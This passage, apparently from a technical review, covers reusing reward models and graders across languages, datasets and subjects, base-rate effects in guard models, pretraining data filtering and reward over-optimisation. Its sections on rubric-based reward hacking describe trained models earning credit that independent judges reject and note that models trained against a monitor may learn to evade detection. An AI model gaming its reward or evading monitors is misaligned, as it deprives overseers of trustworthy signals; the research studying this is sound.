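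| Turkish | 61.8 | 66.3 | 63.3 | 64.9 |
| Vietnamese | 52.3 | 61.2 | 66.2 | 64.7 |

In dialogue, the Spanish reward model reached 71.4% on English replies and the English one reached 67.6%. On Spanish replies, the Spanish model reached 56.4% and the English one only 52.0%.

All 22 borrowed pairings scored above 50%, and 12 beat the native reward model. People judged only 100 answers per pairing for best-of-N and 250 for PPO, so the margins of error for each pairing are about 10 and 6 points. Borrowing clearly helped overall, but the human results are too noisy to show whether a borrowed reward model is better or worse than a native one.

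A Google language model, PaLM-2-L, judged all 36 summarisation pairings. Its judgements matched people's on English summaries 65% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. With best-of-N sampling (N = 64), the 30 pairings that borrowed a reward model from another language had an average win rate of 58.8%. The obvious alternative, translating the ratings data into the target language and training a new reward model on it, averaged 57.5%. The difference is small, but one borrowed reward model can serve every language, which avoids training a new one for each.

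Wu and colleagues offer a hypothesis for why a foreign reward model sometimes beat the native one. Suppose the well-rated Spanish summaries in the training data happened to contain certain words, so the Spanish reward model gives higher scores to summaries that contain them. A language model writing in Spanish can learn to use those words whether or not they improve the summary, but one writing in Turkish almost never produces them, so it can't exploit the error.

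To test this, they tried to predict each reward model's scores from word counts alone. Word counts explained 65% of the variation when a reward model scored its own language and 63% when it scored another. The gap is in the predicted direction but too small to explain much, and it could also arise because a reward model recognises fewer words in a foreign language. The published win rates don't show a general penalty for native reward models either. The six native pairings averaged 58.7% in the PaLM-2-L test, almost the same as the borrowed pairings. With PPO, which gives a model more opportunity to exploit errors, win rates judged by GPT-4 averaged 59.0% for native pairings and 58.4% for borrowed ones.

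It seems more likely that some of the reward models were better than others. In the PaLM-2-L test, the English reward model gave the best results in all six languages. It was trained on 14,031 ratings, and each of the others on fewer than 9,000. This can't be the whole explanation, however, because the Vietnamese reward model did best in five of the six languages under PPO with GPT-4 as the judge. On Vietnamese test data, it was about as accurate as always guessing the more common label. Across languages, accuracy on labelled data barely predicted which reward model would give the best results.

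### Later multilingual tests

In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) used the same training content in every language, whereas the data in *Reuse Your Rewards* differed from language to language. They machine-translated 86,000 English preference pairs into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese, then trained a reward model on each version. On a translated copy of RewardBench, the English-trained reward models beat the ones trained in the test language in all eight comparisons, by 2.6 to 6.0 points. The models trained in the test language learned only from machine translations, so the result might not hold against models trained on data from native speakers.

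The English reward models still made many more mistakes in other languages than in English. ArmoRM, the reward model that Razin and colleagues used as the ground truth in their experiments, got 90.4% of the English pairs right, 80.1% of the Spanish ones and 69.6% of the Chinese ones, so its error rate was roughly three times as high in Chinese as in English. The accuracy of a judge with 70 billion parameters fell from 90.0% to 74.1%.

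*M-RewardBench* (2024) found that reward models performed significantly worse across 23 other languages than in English. They did better in languages with more resources and on better translations of the test, so some of the apparent loss may come from bad translations. *mR3* (2025) also describes existing reward models as weaker outside English. In *CroCo* (2026), two newer graders, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, outperformed earlier ones on M-RewardBench, so the 2024 figures probably overstate the loss with current models.

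An imperfect reward model can still help choose among answers. *Test-Time Scaling with Repeated Sampling Improves Multilingual Text Generation* (2025) reports gains from using two readily available reward models, chosen for their English benchmark scores, to select outputs in other languages. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) found that translating answers into English first made the scores unreliable, probably because translation distorts the answers. Its English-based reward, applied directly to the original answers, was right on 71% of English pairs, 69% of French pairs and 61% of Spanish pairs.

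Differences like these matter more when one model trains in several languages. *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR* (2026) examines training in which an automatic checker compares each final answer with a known one. A weak checker may reject a correct answer because the model wrote it in an unexpected form. If this happens more often in some languages, training discourages correct answers in those languages, even if the checker's average accuracy seems acceptable.

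### A new dataset in the same language

A change in the kind of English a reward model is scoring is harder to notice than a change of language. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with weak-to-strong training, which imitates a future in which people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A small language model learns from a dataset's original preference labels and then labels more pairs. A larger model learns only from the small model's labels. The paper tested the resulting reward models on their own dataset and on others meant to measure the same quality.

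The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of Llama models trained on HelpSteer3, a public set of helpfulness preferences. The last row shows the accuracy a large model reaches with the tested dataset's own labels.

| Reward model | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, original labels | 74.0 | 53.0 | 63.9 |
| Large model, small model's labels | 75.7 | 54.4 | 68.7 |
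| The same with ANCHOR | 77.6 | 61.2 | 71.8 |
| Large model, original labels | 79.3 | 61.0 | 73.5 |
| Large model trained on the tested dataset | 79.3 | 72.6 | 77.3 |

The second reward model scores well on HelpSteer3 but barely better than chance on Anthropic Helpful. The weak labels are only part of the reason, because with the original labels, accuracy on Anthropic Helpful is still 11.6 points below that of a reward model trained on that dataset. Averaged over all the transfers in the study, reward models trained on weak labels were 6.4 points less accurate than ones trained on the test dataset. The gap was still 5.2 points when the large model learned from its source dataset's original labels, so the change of dataset caused most of it.

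The remedy, ANCHOR, assumes that a language model has useful general knowledge of what makes an answer good before it sees any preference data. Training on one dataset may overwrite some of it with that dataset's peculiarities. ANCHOR therefore keeps a frozen copy of the original model and penalises the reward model for moving its activations away from the copy's:

$$L = L_{\text{preference}} + \lambda\cdot\frac{1}{Td}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\lVert h_t-h_t^{\text{frozen}}\big\rVert^2$$

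Here h_t is the list of d activations in the last layer at the t-th token of an answer, T is the number of tokens in the answer, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty applies to both answers in a pair. Le and colleagues used λ = 0.0001, which worked best but was also the smallest value they tried, so an even smaller one might work better. The method adds about 14% to training time and no time after training.

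Hong and colleagues had already found a similar pattern across languages. Training on English preferences changed their models' internal representations least, and training on Korean changed them most. These differences roughly matched the differences in accuracy.

ANCHOR reduced the average shortfall from 6.4 to 5.5 points. That 0.9-point reduction removed nearly all of the shortfall that came from weak labels, but the larger part that came from changing datasets remained. In one case, a Qwen reward model trained on HelpSteer3 scored lower on Anthropic Helpful with ANCHOR (56.8%) than without it (59.4%).

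The datasets may not agree on what "helpful" means. Preferred answers average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. People compared the answers in both datasets but followed different instructions, while GPT-4 provided the preferences in UltraFeedback. The study can't separate the effects of these differences, and some of the loss may come from disagreement between the labels, which no training method could remove.

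Transfer can also work in only one direction, as it did between two harmlessness datasets, RAIL and PKU-SafeRLHF. A Llama reward model trained on RAIL's original labels scored 96.5% on PKU-SafeRLHF, while one trained on PKU-SafeRLHF scored 89.3%. On RAIL, the PKU-trained model scored 81.2% and the RAIL-trained model scored 91.1%.

### Using unlabelled examples from the new setting

A team often has plenty of text from the new setting but no labels for it. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) presents a method for this situation called DIAL. It needs labelled preferences from a source setting, such as English, and unlabelled answers from a target setting, such as Korean.

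DIAL removes a language model's final output layer and adds two small components that both read the model's internal representation of an answer. The reward head returns the usual score, and the critic tries to tell source answers from target answers. Training repeats three steps:

1. The critic learns to score source answers high and target answers low. The difference between the two averages estimates the Wasserstein distance, roughly how far one set of representations would have to move to match the other. A penalty stops the critic's scores from changing too steeply, since otherwise the difference could grow without limit.
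2. The language model changes its representations to shrink that difference, so English and Korean answers become harder to tell apart.
3. The reward head and the language model learn from the labelled source preferences with the Bradley–Terry penalty. This separates good answers from bad ones in English, and the separation should carry over if good Korean answers now sit close to good English ones.

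A theorem gives the reasoning behind the method:

$$\epsilon_T \;\le\; \epsilon_S + \tfrac{K}{2}\,W_1(\mu_S,\mu_T)$$

The reward model's error on the target data, ε_T, is at most its error on the source data, ε_S, plus a multiple of the Wasserstein distance W₁ between the two sets of data. The multiple depends on K, which limits how quickly the reward can change from one answer to another. The theorem assumes that a single true reward applies in both settings. If Korean readers and English readers want different things, making the representations of the two languages more similar doesn't help.

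Wu and Choudhury tested DIAL on four kinds of transfer with Gemma-2b, a small open model. The last column shows the same model's results with labels from the target.

| Transfer | Source labels only | DIAL | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese (accuracy) | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Formally rewritten posts to real internet posts (accuracy) | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Ten labelled examples to a whole safety dataset (accuracy) | 0.85 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
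| Fragments of student arguments to whole essays (rank correlation) | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.86 |

Across languages, DIAL did as well as labels in the target language. The test was favourable because the Korean, Thai and Chinese texts were machine-translated from the same English dataset, so the source and target texts closely matched in content. On essays, DIAL closed only about a seventh of the gap, and a simpler method that kept training the model to write the preferred source answers did slightly better. A good essay needs more than good fragments, so the source labels probably missed much of what the essay graders rewarded.

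DIAL can also align the source and target data incorrectly. Wu and Choudhury give the example of a task that asks for the odd one out, where the source examples have one vegetable among fruits and the target examples have one fruit among vegetables. The model could align fruits in one set with vegetables in the other and learn the rule "choose whatever isn't a fruit", which works on the source and fails on the target. They suggest using more varied target data to guard against this.

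### From mathematics to other subjects

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, usually with the probability that the step is correct. Most of these models were trained on mathematics. In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how well they work in other subjects, using college-level multiple-choice questions, up to 150 per subject. A Llama model wrote 16 solutions to each question, and each solution counted as a vote for its answer, weighted by its lowest step score. The table shows the accuracy of an unweighted majority vote and the points gained by weighting the votes.

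| Subject | Majority vote | Math-Shepherd | Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.40 | +1.73 | +4.80 |
| Physics | 58.53 | +3.34 | +2.94 |
| Chemistry | 58.67 | +1.46 | +2.00 |
| Biology | 75.38 | 0.00 | +0.31 |
| Law | 35.93 | +1.31 | +0.35 |
| History | 49.20 | +0.67 | +0.20 |
| Philosophy | 44.83 | −0.13 | +0.34 |

The stronger reward model, Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM, improved scores by 4.80 points in mathematics and by an average of 0.71 in the other subjects. Much of the benefit carried over to physics and chemistry, presumably because their solutions contain a lot of calculation. One question is worth about 0.7 points in most subjects, so the gains in law, history and philosophy are close to zero.

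Weighted voting also hides some of the weakness, since poor weights have little effect on the result when most solutions agree. When used alone to pick the winning solution, the mathematics reward models did no better than a plain majority vote in subjects outside mathematics. A team that reuses a process reward model for law would therefore be safer using it to weight votes than to pick a single answer.

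The clearest success is the reuse of mathematics reward models on computer code. In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one process reward model on mathematics and another on code, both from the same 72-billion-parameter model. They used each to choose among programs written by three language models on four coding tests. The mathematics-trained reward model did better in eight of the twelve comparisons, tied in two and did worse in two. With the smallest language model, it raised the score on one test, LiveCodeBench, from 14.2% to 22.6%, compared with 18.7% for the code-trained reward model. The mathematics data included human labels, while the code labels came from language models, so better labels may explain some of this advantage.

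Transfer from code to mathematics also seems to work. *ReCode* (2025) used a reward model for reasoning about code to train a mathematics model, which performed 7.4% better, in relative terms, than one trained the same way without rewards for reasoning.

To cover subjects further from mathematics, Zeng and colleagues further trained a mathematics reward model on 84,098 solutions from 14 subjects. A larger language model, given the correct answers, labelled the solutions by looking for the first bad step in each. A manual check suggested that about 75% of the solutions had correct labels. When the researchers removed the correct answer and the definitions of good and bad steps from the instructions, the labelling model's agreement with people on the solutions it had labelled correct dropped from 83% to 7%. Even with imperfect labels, the new reward model beat the mathematics ones in every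 subject. In a comparison on law questions, it improved on the majority vote by 7.9%, while Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM improved on it by 1.3%.

The variety of subjects mattered as well as the amount of data. A random sample from all the subjects worked better than an equally large sample of mathematics, even on mathematics questions. A variety of languages may also help. In *Demystifying Multilingual Chain-of-Thought in Process Reward Modeling*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained process reward models on seven languages and found better average accuracy across eleven languages, although the result depended on the number of training languages and the amount of English data.

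*ContextPRM* (2025) trains a reward model to score whether each step follows coherently from the ones before, rather than whether it is correct by the standards of one subject, and reports consistent gains outside mathematics. Coherence probably transfers more easily because judging it requires less specialist knowledge. But a reward model that scores coherence can still give a high score to a legal argument that rests on a case a court has overturned.

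### What the successes have in common

Reuse has worked best when "good" means the same thing in both settings. For example, summaries should be accurate in any language, and a faulty deduction is an error in both a proof and a program. Wu and colleagues expect reward models to transfer less well on tasks that depend on culture. Most of the multilingual studies can't test this, because Hong's group, *M-RewardBench* and DIAL all used translated English answers with their original labels. If Korean readers prefer a different kind of reply, a reward model that applies English readers' preferences would still score well on these tests. *Reuse Your Rewards* is stronger evidence here because its summaries and dialogues came with human ratings in each language.

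The underlying language model also has to be competent in both settings. Zeng and colleagues gave the same 14-subject training to a reward model built on a Qwen model specialised in mathematics, and it did worse than the Llama-based one. They attribute this to the Qwen model's limited general knowledge. A reward model can't learn much about legal reasoning from a few thousand questions if its underlying model has little knowledge of law.

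Meeting both conditions doesn't guarantee success. In Hong's experiment, the English reward model built on Llama scored 26.7 points higher than the Chinese one on reasoning in Chinese, but 14.0 points lower on ordinary Chinese chat, where it was right only 54.7% of the time. Both used the same underlying model, and the labels were translations of the same English preferences, so neither condition explains the difference. A team building a Chinese chatbot could not have spotted the weakness in chat from the English model's average over all categories, which was 70.2%.

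## Using a score for a different job

A grader can fail even on the kind of text it was built for if somebody uses its scores for a different decision. Developers may build a reward model to pick the better of two answers, then use it to select which of a million answers go into a training set. They may test a classifier on a set in which half the texts are harmful, then use it to screen a service where almost every text is harmless. They may also take an LLM judge that they used to measure a model's quality and use its scores as the reward for training that model. In each case, the grader's accuracy in the first job is a poor guide to its accuracy in the second.

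### From ranking to absolute scoring

As the egg example showed, adding 10 to the scores of both answers changes nothing for a Bradley–Terry reward model. The amount added can also differ from prompt to prompt. Take any function c(x) that depends on the prompt but not on the answer, and add it to the reward:

$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)+c(x)$$

The term c(x) cancels in any comparison between answers to the same prompt, so no amount of comparison data can show which of the two reward models is right.

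Suppose the answers to prompt A score 4 and 3, the answers to prompt B score −1 and −3, and a developer keeps every answer that scores above 0. The last two columns show what happens after subtracting 3.5 from the scores for A and adding 2 to the scores for B.

| Answer | Score | Kept? | Shifted score | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, better | 4 | yes | 0.5 | yes |
| A, worse | 3 | yes | −0.5 | no |
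| B, better | −1 | no | 1 | yes |
| B, worse | −3 | no | −1 | no |

The original scores keep A's worse answer and drop B's better one, while the shifted scores keep the better answer to each prompt. Both sets fit the preference data equally well. The original decisions could be right if A is an easy question with two good answers and B is a hard one with two bad answers, but the comparisons contain no information about whether that is the case.

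*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends adding a calibration layer when a reward score has to work as a probability, for example to block unsafe answers. But a layer that takes only the score as input gives higher probabilities to higher scores, so A's worse answer will still rank above B's better one. The layer would also need information about the prompt.

Reinforcement learning mostly avoids the problem, because c(x) adds the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt and so doesn't change which answers score above average. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) gives the general principle that ambiguity in a learned reward is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same outcome in the application.

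Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, found an extreme example in a small grid where an agent earns 1 for reaching a goal block and 0 otherwise. The reward function learned a different rule, which was roughly to return 0 if a goal block is visible and 1 if not. This worked because the agent covers the block when it reaches it. In a new grid with two goal blocks, the function returned about 0 when the agent reached one of them and slightly negative values otherwise. It was useless for measuring success because it never returned a value near 1. But agents trained on it did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward, because reaching a goal still scored higher than not reaching one.

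### Reward models as data filters

Absolute scores matter most when a developer filters a dataset, because the developer has to compare answers to different prompts. *LLMSR@XLLM25* (2025), for example, describes keeping synthetic reasoning examples whose reward-model score was above 0. If a reward model learned from comparisons alone, nothing in its training makes 0 the boundary between good and bad. *FineInstructions* (2026) used a ready-made LLM judge with a five-point scale and kept question-and-answer pairs that scored at least 4. That cutoff is easier to defend because the scale has written descriptions, with 1 meaning an irrelevant answer and 5 meaning one that addresses the query without padding.

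In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) measured how well reward models select helpful answers. They took 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated four answers to each prompt for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Six reward models scored all 1,512 answers, and the researchers kept each model's top-scoring 30%. A random selection would have had an average rating of 2.83, and a perfect one 3.73. The reward models' selections averaged between 3.20 and 3.33, roughly half of the possible improvement over random selection.

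That is better than the argument about c(x) might suggest. Comparisons don't determine the level of the scores for each prompt, but the level a neural network learns can still be informative. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this by removing the level from the scores. They had two other language models write 12 reference answers to each prompt, then subtracted the average score of those answers from the rated answers' scores. The order within each prompt stayed the same, but the average rating of the selected answers fell for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. After the subtraction, more of the selected answers came from prompts where all four answers were poor.

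Developers are usually advised to compare scores only between answers to the same prompt. That advice is right for finding the best answer to each prompt, but a developer who wants the best answers overall loses useful information by following it when some prompts have much better answers than others.

The level isn't always informative, though. In a later dataset, HelpSteer2, average human ratings hardly differed between prompts, yet differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in the reward models' scores. Cutoffs also transferred badly. For five of the six reward models, a cutoff that kept 30% of the answers in one half of HelpSteer kept 46% to 60% of those in HelpSteer2. A developer who moves to a new dataset should at least choose a new cutoff, either by fixing the share of answers to keep or by checking a sample of answers that score near the cutoff.

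Another remedy is to train the reward model for the new job. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models on the ratings themselves and varied only how the training treated each prompt's average rating. One version learned to match the average and another ignored it. Among models with 1.7 billion parameters, the version that ignored the average did slightly better on the standard accuracy test, which measures ranking within a prompt (76.1% against 75.3%). But it was a worse filter across prompts, where the answers it selected had an average rating 0.118 points lower.

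It's less clear how much a better selection improves the model trained on it. In a preliminary test, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found no difference between models fine-tuned on data filtered with and without the subtraction. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025) compared reward-model filtering with random samples of the same size and found large benefits on some datasets and smaller ones on others. The team used these results to choose which datasets to filter, which seems sensible.

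Conversely, a score that rates answers acceptably across many prompts can be poor at picking the best answer to a single prompt. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. Across all the answers, its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels, which many teams would accept, but within prompts the correlation was only 0.27. Choosing the highest-scoring answer gave 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have given. Much of the overall correlation came from distinguishing prompts where all the answers were good from prompts where all were bad, which doesn't help in choosing among the four answers to one prompt.

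GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, so two answers to the same prompt tied in 67% of comparisons. Asking it to compare two answers directly removed most of the ties. On 7,000 pairs, direct comparison raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61%, though 500 of those pairs were very easy. The gains were less consistent when GPT-5 chose among four answers.

### From a balanced test to rare events

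Test sets for classifiers often contain similar numbers of harmful and harmless examples, because this gives a precise estimate of both kinds of error. Harmful cases are usually rare in actual use. Take a guard model with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98, and give it 10,000 prompts:

| | 50% are violations | 0.5% are violations |
|---|---|---|
| Violations flagged | 4,500 of 5,000 | 45 of 50 |
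| Harmless prompts flagged | 100 of 5,000 | 199 of 9,950 |
| Share of flags that are right | 98% | 18% |

With prevalence π, the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{\text{sensitivity}\times\pi}{\text{sensitivity}\times\pi+(1-\text{specificity})\times(1-\pi)}$$

A flag multiplies the odds of a violation by sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity), which is 0.90/0.02 = 45 here. That raises even odds to 45 to 1, but it raises odds of 1 to 199 only to 45 to 199, so a flagged prompt in the second case is still probably harmless.

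The F1 score, a common summary of a classifier's performance, has the same weakness. It is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and the share of flags that are correct. The same guard model has an F1 of 0.94 on the balanced set and 0.31 when violations are rare.

Raising the threshold usually makes a larger share of flags correct, but the model then misses more violations. If sensitivity stayed at 0.90, specificity would have to reach about 99.95% for 90% of flags to be correct at this prevalence. Testing for that takes far more harmless examples than most test sets contain. Even with no false alarms, a tester would need about 6,000 harmless examples to be 95% confident that the false alarm rate was below 0.05%. Those examples should come from the service where the guard model will run, since harmless prompts in a test set may be easier to recognise.

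The right threshold also depends on how much harm a false alarm does. If a company suspends every user whose prompt is flagged, a precision of 18% is disastrous. If it only removes flagged documents from a huge training set, the same grader would remove 2.4% of the documents, most of them harmless, and the loss might not matter.

### Classifiers as pretraining filters

Anthropic tried this kind of filtering on pretraining data, the text from which a language model first learns. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) tested six methods for removing information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These included a small language model fine-tuned on labelled examples, the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions on what to flag, and a search for dangerous names.

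The researchers had no labelled documents to test the methods on, so they made some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote harmless documents by answering ordinary chemistry and biology questions. A version of the model without the usual refusals wrote harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP, a test of knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction. On these documents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with instructions, had the best F1 score, 0.96, and the small fine-tuned model had 0.94.

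Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole collection, so the researchers tried the small model alone, the small model combined with the name search, and a two-step filter using both the small model and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They then pretrained new models from scratch on the filtered data. The two-step filter failed, and models trained on its output did slightly better on WMDP than models trained on unfiltered data. The small model alone worked, and adding the name search didn't consistently help.

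The F1 scores ranked the methods in the wrong order. They should have been more relevant than usual, because the synthetic harmful documents answered questions from the same test that later measured the filter's effect. Chen and colleagues suggest that real pretraining documents differ too much from the synthetic ones.

With the chosen filter and threshold, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the part above chance fell from 8.7 to 5.8 points, which is the 33% reduction that Anthropic reports. Scores on general knowledge, science, prose, code and mathematics didn't fall significantly, although the mathematics results were noisy. The filter therefore removed some of the model's dangerous knowledge with little effect on its other scores. But the unfiltered model already scored close to chance on WMDP, so the experiment can't show how well the filter would work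 for a model that knows much more.

The experiment mostly reused a method. The fine-tuned classifier was built the same way as Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers", starting from a written list of what is and isn't allowed. Anthropic developed those to screen conversations with its chatbots. Chen and colleagues say they built the classifiers in the experiment, and they don't report running a finished chatbot classifier on pretraining data. The closest thing to a reused grader is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic built as a general assistant, and the filter that included it was the one that failed. The researchers think instructions alone may not define harm precisely enough, whereas fine-tuning lets a model learn what counts as harmful from labelled examples.

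Other groups have also studied data filtering. *Deep Ignorance* investigates whether it makes open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and change, harder to turn to harmful uses. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters individual tokens instead of whole documents. This could keep the harmless parts of a document, but it requires a more precise grader than document-level filtering does.

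### From measuring to selecting and training

A grader that wrongly passes 2% of bad answers is accurate enough for many measurements. If a model gives one bad answer to each of 100 questions, the grader will pass about two of them and report a success rate of 2% instead of 0%. Now suppose the model writes 100 bad answers to one question and the user gets one that passes. If the grader's errors are independent, the probability that at least one bad answer passes is

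$$1-0.98^{100}\approx 0.87$$

The user would receive a bad answer with the grader's approval 87% of the time. With 10 answers the figure would be 18%, and with 300 over 99%. The grader is equally accurate in all three cases, but selecting from more answers is more likely to turn up a bad one that it wrongly approves.

Errors on answers to the same question are rarely independent, because the answers resemble each other. This usually makes the probability lower than 87%. Training can still be worse than independent sampling, because a model rewarded for a bad answer becomes more likely to write similar ones.

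Researchers call the result over-optimisation: the score continues to rise after true quality has levelled off or begun to fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of it for language models. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and called its scores the "gold" reward. Smaller reward models learned from its preferences, and the researchers then used them for best-of-N sampling and PPO. The gold reward rose at first and later fell, following these formulas:

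$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here d measures distance from the original model. It is the square root of the KL divergence, which PPO's KL penalty limits. The fitted number α describes the early gain, and β describes how quickly the reward model's errors reduce it. In best-of-N sampling, the gold reward peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

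Random error alone wouldn't explain the fall in quality. Suppose a score is true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. On average, half of any increase in score would then be a real improvement, so quality would rise more slowly than the score but never drop. The fall means that the errors are of a different kind, perhaps because optimisation reaches unusual answers that the reward model scores especially inaccurately.

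Larger reward models and more preference data both delayed or reduced the damage, but Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. They prove, for a simplified model, that the largest possible gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

where M is the number of comparisons in the preference data and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds about log M, moving further from the original model brings no more true improvement and risks over-optimisation. They tested the formula with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters, up to 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. It fitted the peak gains well, with an R² of 0.992 in the main test, though plain log M did almost as well at 0.990.

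Adding data helps slowly because the formula uses the square root of the logarithm of M, the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases √log M by only about 40%. The experiments used simulated preferences, and they reweighted or selected existing answers, so the formula still needs testing with human judges and full training runs.

The same problem occurs when the grader is an LLM judge with a rubric, a list of criteria for each prompt. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong judge. A panel of three leading models that were not used in training checked the results. Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated the share of criteria for which an answer had newly received credit that all three panel models rejected.

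| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with panel before training | New credits the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Before training, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, wrongly gave credit on about 10% of the medical criteria. By the end, about two-thirds of the new credits in medicine were wrong. These figures have different denominators, but the rise in wrong credits during training means the judge's approval had become much weaker evidence of a good answer. More generally, training a model against any monitor can make the monitor less informative, because the model may learn to avoid detection without giving up the monitored behaviour.

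The kinds of error hardly changed during training. The most common was accepting an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion. The strong judge made the same kinds of errors about a seventh as often. Checking a judge's errors beforehand can therefore show which weaknesses training is likely to exploit, but not how often the errors will occur later.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports a proof that improvement followed by decline is inevitable for a broad class of methods like best-of-N. A training run can still end before the decline starts. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the medical model was still improving on HealthBench, a separate medical test, when training ended. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the model's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

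### Keeping a separate grader for evaluation

The score used in training usually keeps rising even when a model over-optimises it, so it can't reveal the problem. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore used two judges, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, and every 20 steps both judges graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. In the medical run, the score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising and reached 72%.

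The gap between the two scores is weak evidence by itself, because one judge may be stricter. But a fixed difference in strictness can't make one score fall while the other rises, so the useful warning sign is when the scores start moving in opposite directions. Claude cost about 20 times as much per token, which is affordable for occasional checks but not for scoring every answer in training.

Yang and colleagues also tried to make the training score harder to exploit. Their method leaves out a random part of the rubric at each step, so the same shortcut doesn't earn a reward every time. With about half the criteria left out, Claude's average score over steps 400 to 600 was 30.1% in medicine, compared with 28.2% without the method, and 57.4% in science, compared with 50.4%. The science score still fell by 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without the method. The peaks were only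 slightly higher with the method, so stopping ordinary training at its peak would have achieved nearly as much, but only the separate judge's scores showed when that peak occurred.

If a second judge is too expensive, Mahmoud and colleagues offer a cheaper signal. They have the trained model write answers while it can see the rubric, and measure how much less likely those answers become when the rubric is removed. This gap shrinks as the model learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. In their four runs, the gap followed the panel's scores closely, with correlations from 0.91 to 0.97, and its best point came within 100 steps of the panel's.

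Two separate judges can also share a flaw if they use the same rubric. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained with the strong judge, leading models that graded with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while leading models that graded without it preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers covered more of the listed points but were less accurate, concise and relevant, and the rubrics contained little to penalise this. At least some of the evaluation should therefore use different instructions as well as a different judge.

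## Perspective API, a comment moderation tool used to build and test language models

Perspective API is the best-documented case of researchers using a grader far outside its original purpose. Jigsaw launched it in 2017 to help websites moderate comments. Researchers soon used it to measure the tone of political debate, to choose training text for language models, and to rate how toxic those models were. The service ends on 31 December 2026.

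### What Jigsaw built

*The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) traces the project to a meeting between Jigsaw staff and women targeted by the Gamergate harassment campaign. Jigsaw concluded that abuse silences people by driving them out of conversations, and it included this idea in its definition of toxicity. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave a discussion.

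A website sends Perspective a short text and gets back scores for toxicity and for narrower attributes such as insult, threat, profanity and identity attack. The toxicity score estimates how likely a reader is to see the text as toxic. It doesn't measure severity, so a mild insult that everyone recognises can score higher than a vicious remark that only some readers understand.

The training labels came from crowd workers, who rated comments on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". At least ten workers rated each comment, and none saw the conversation it came from.

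Jigsaw expected people to make most final decisions. A moderator could sort a queue of comments by score, or a website could warn a commenter before a post went up. Coral, a commenting platform for news sites, let each site choose a score threshold, with 0.8 as the default. Jigsaw advised against fully automated moderation and against using the scores to judge a person's character.

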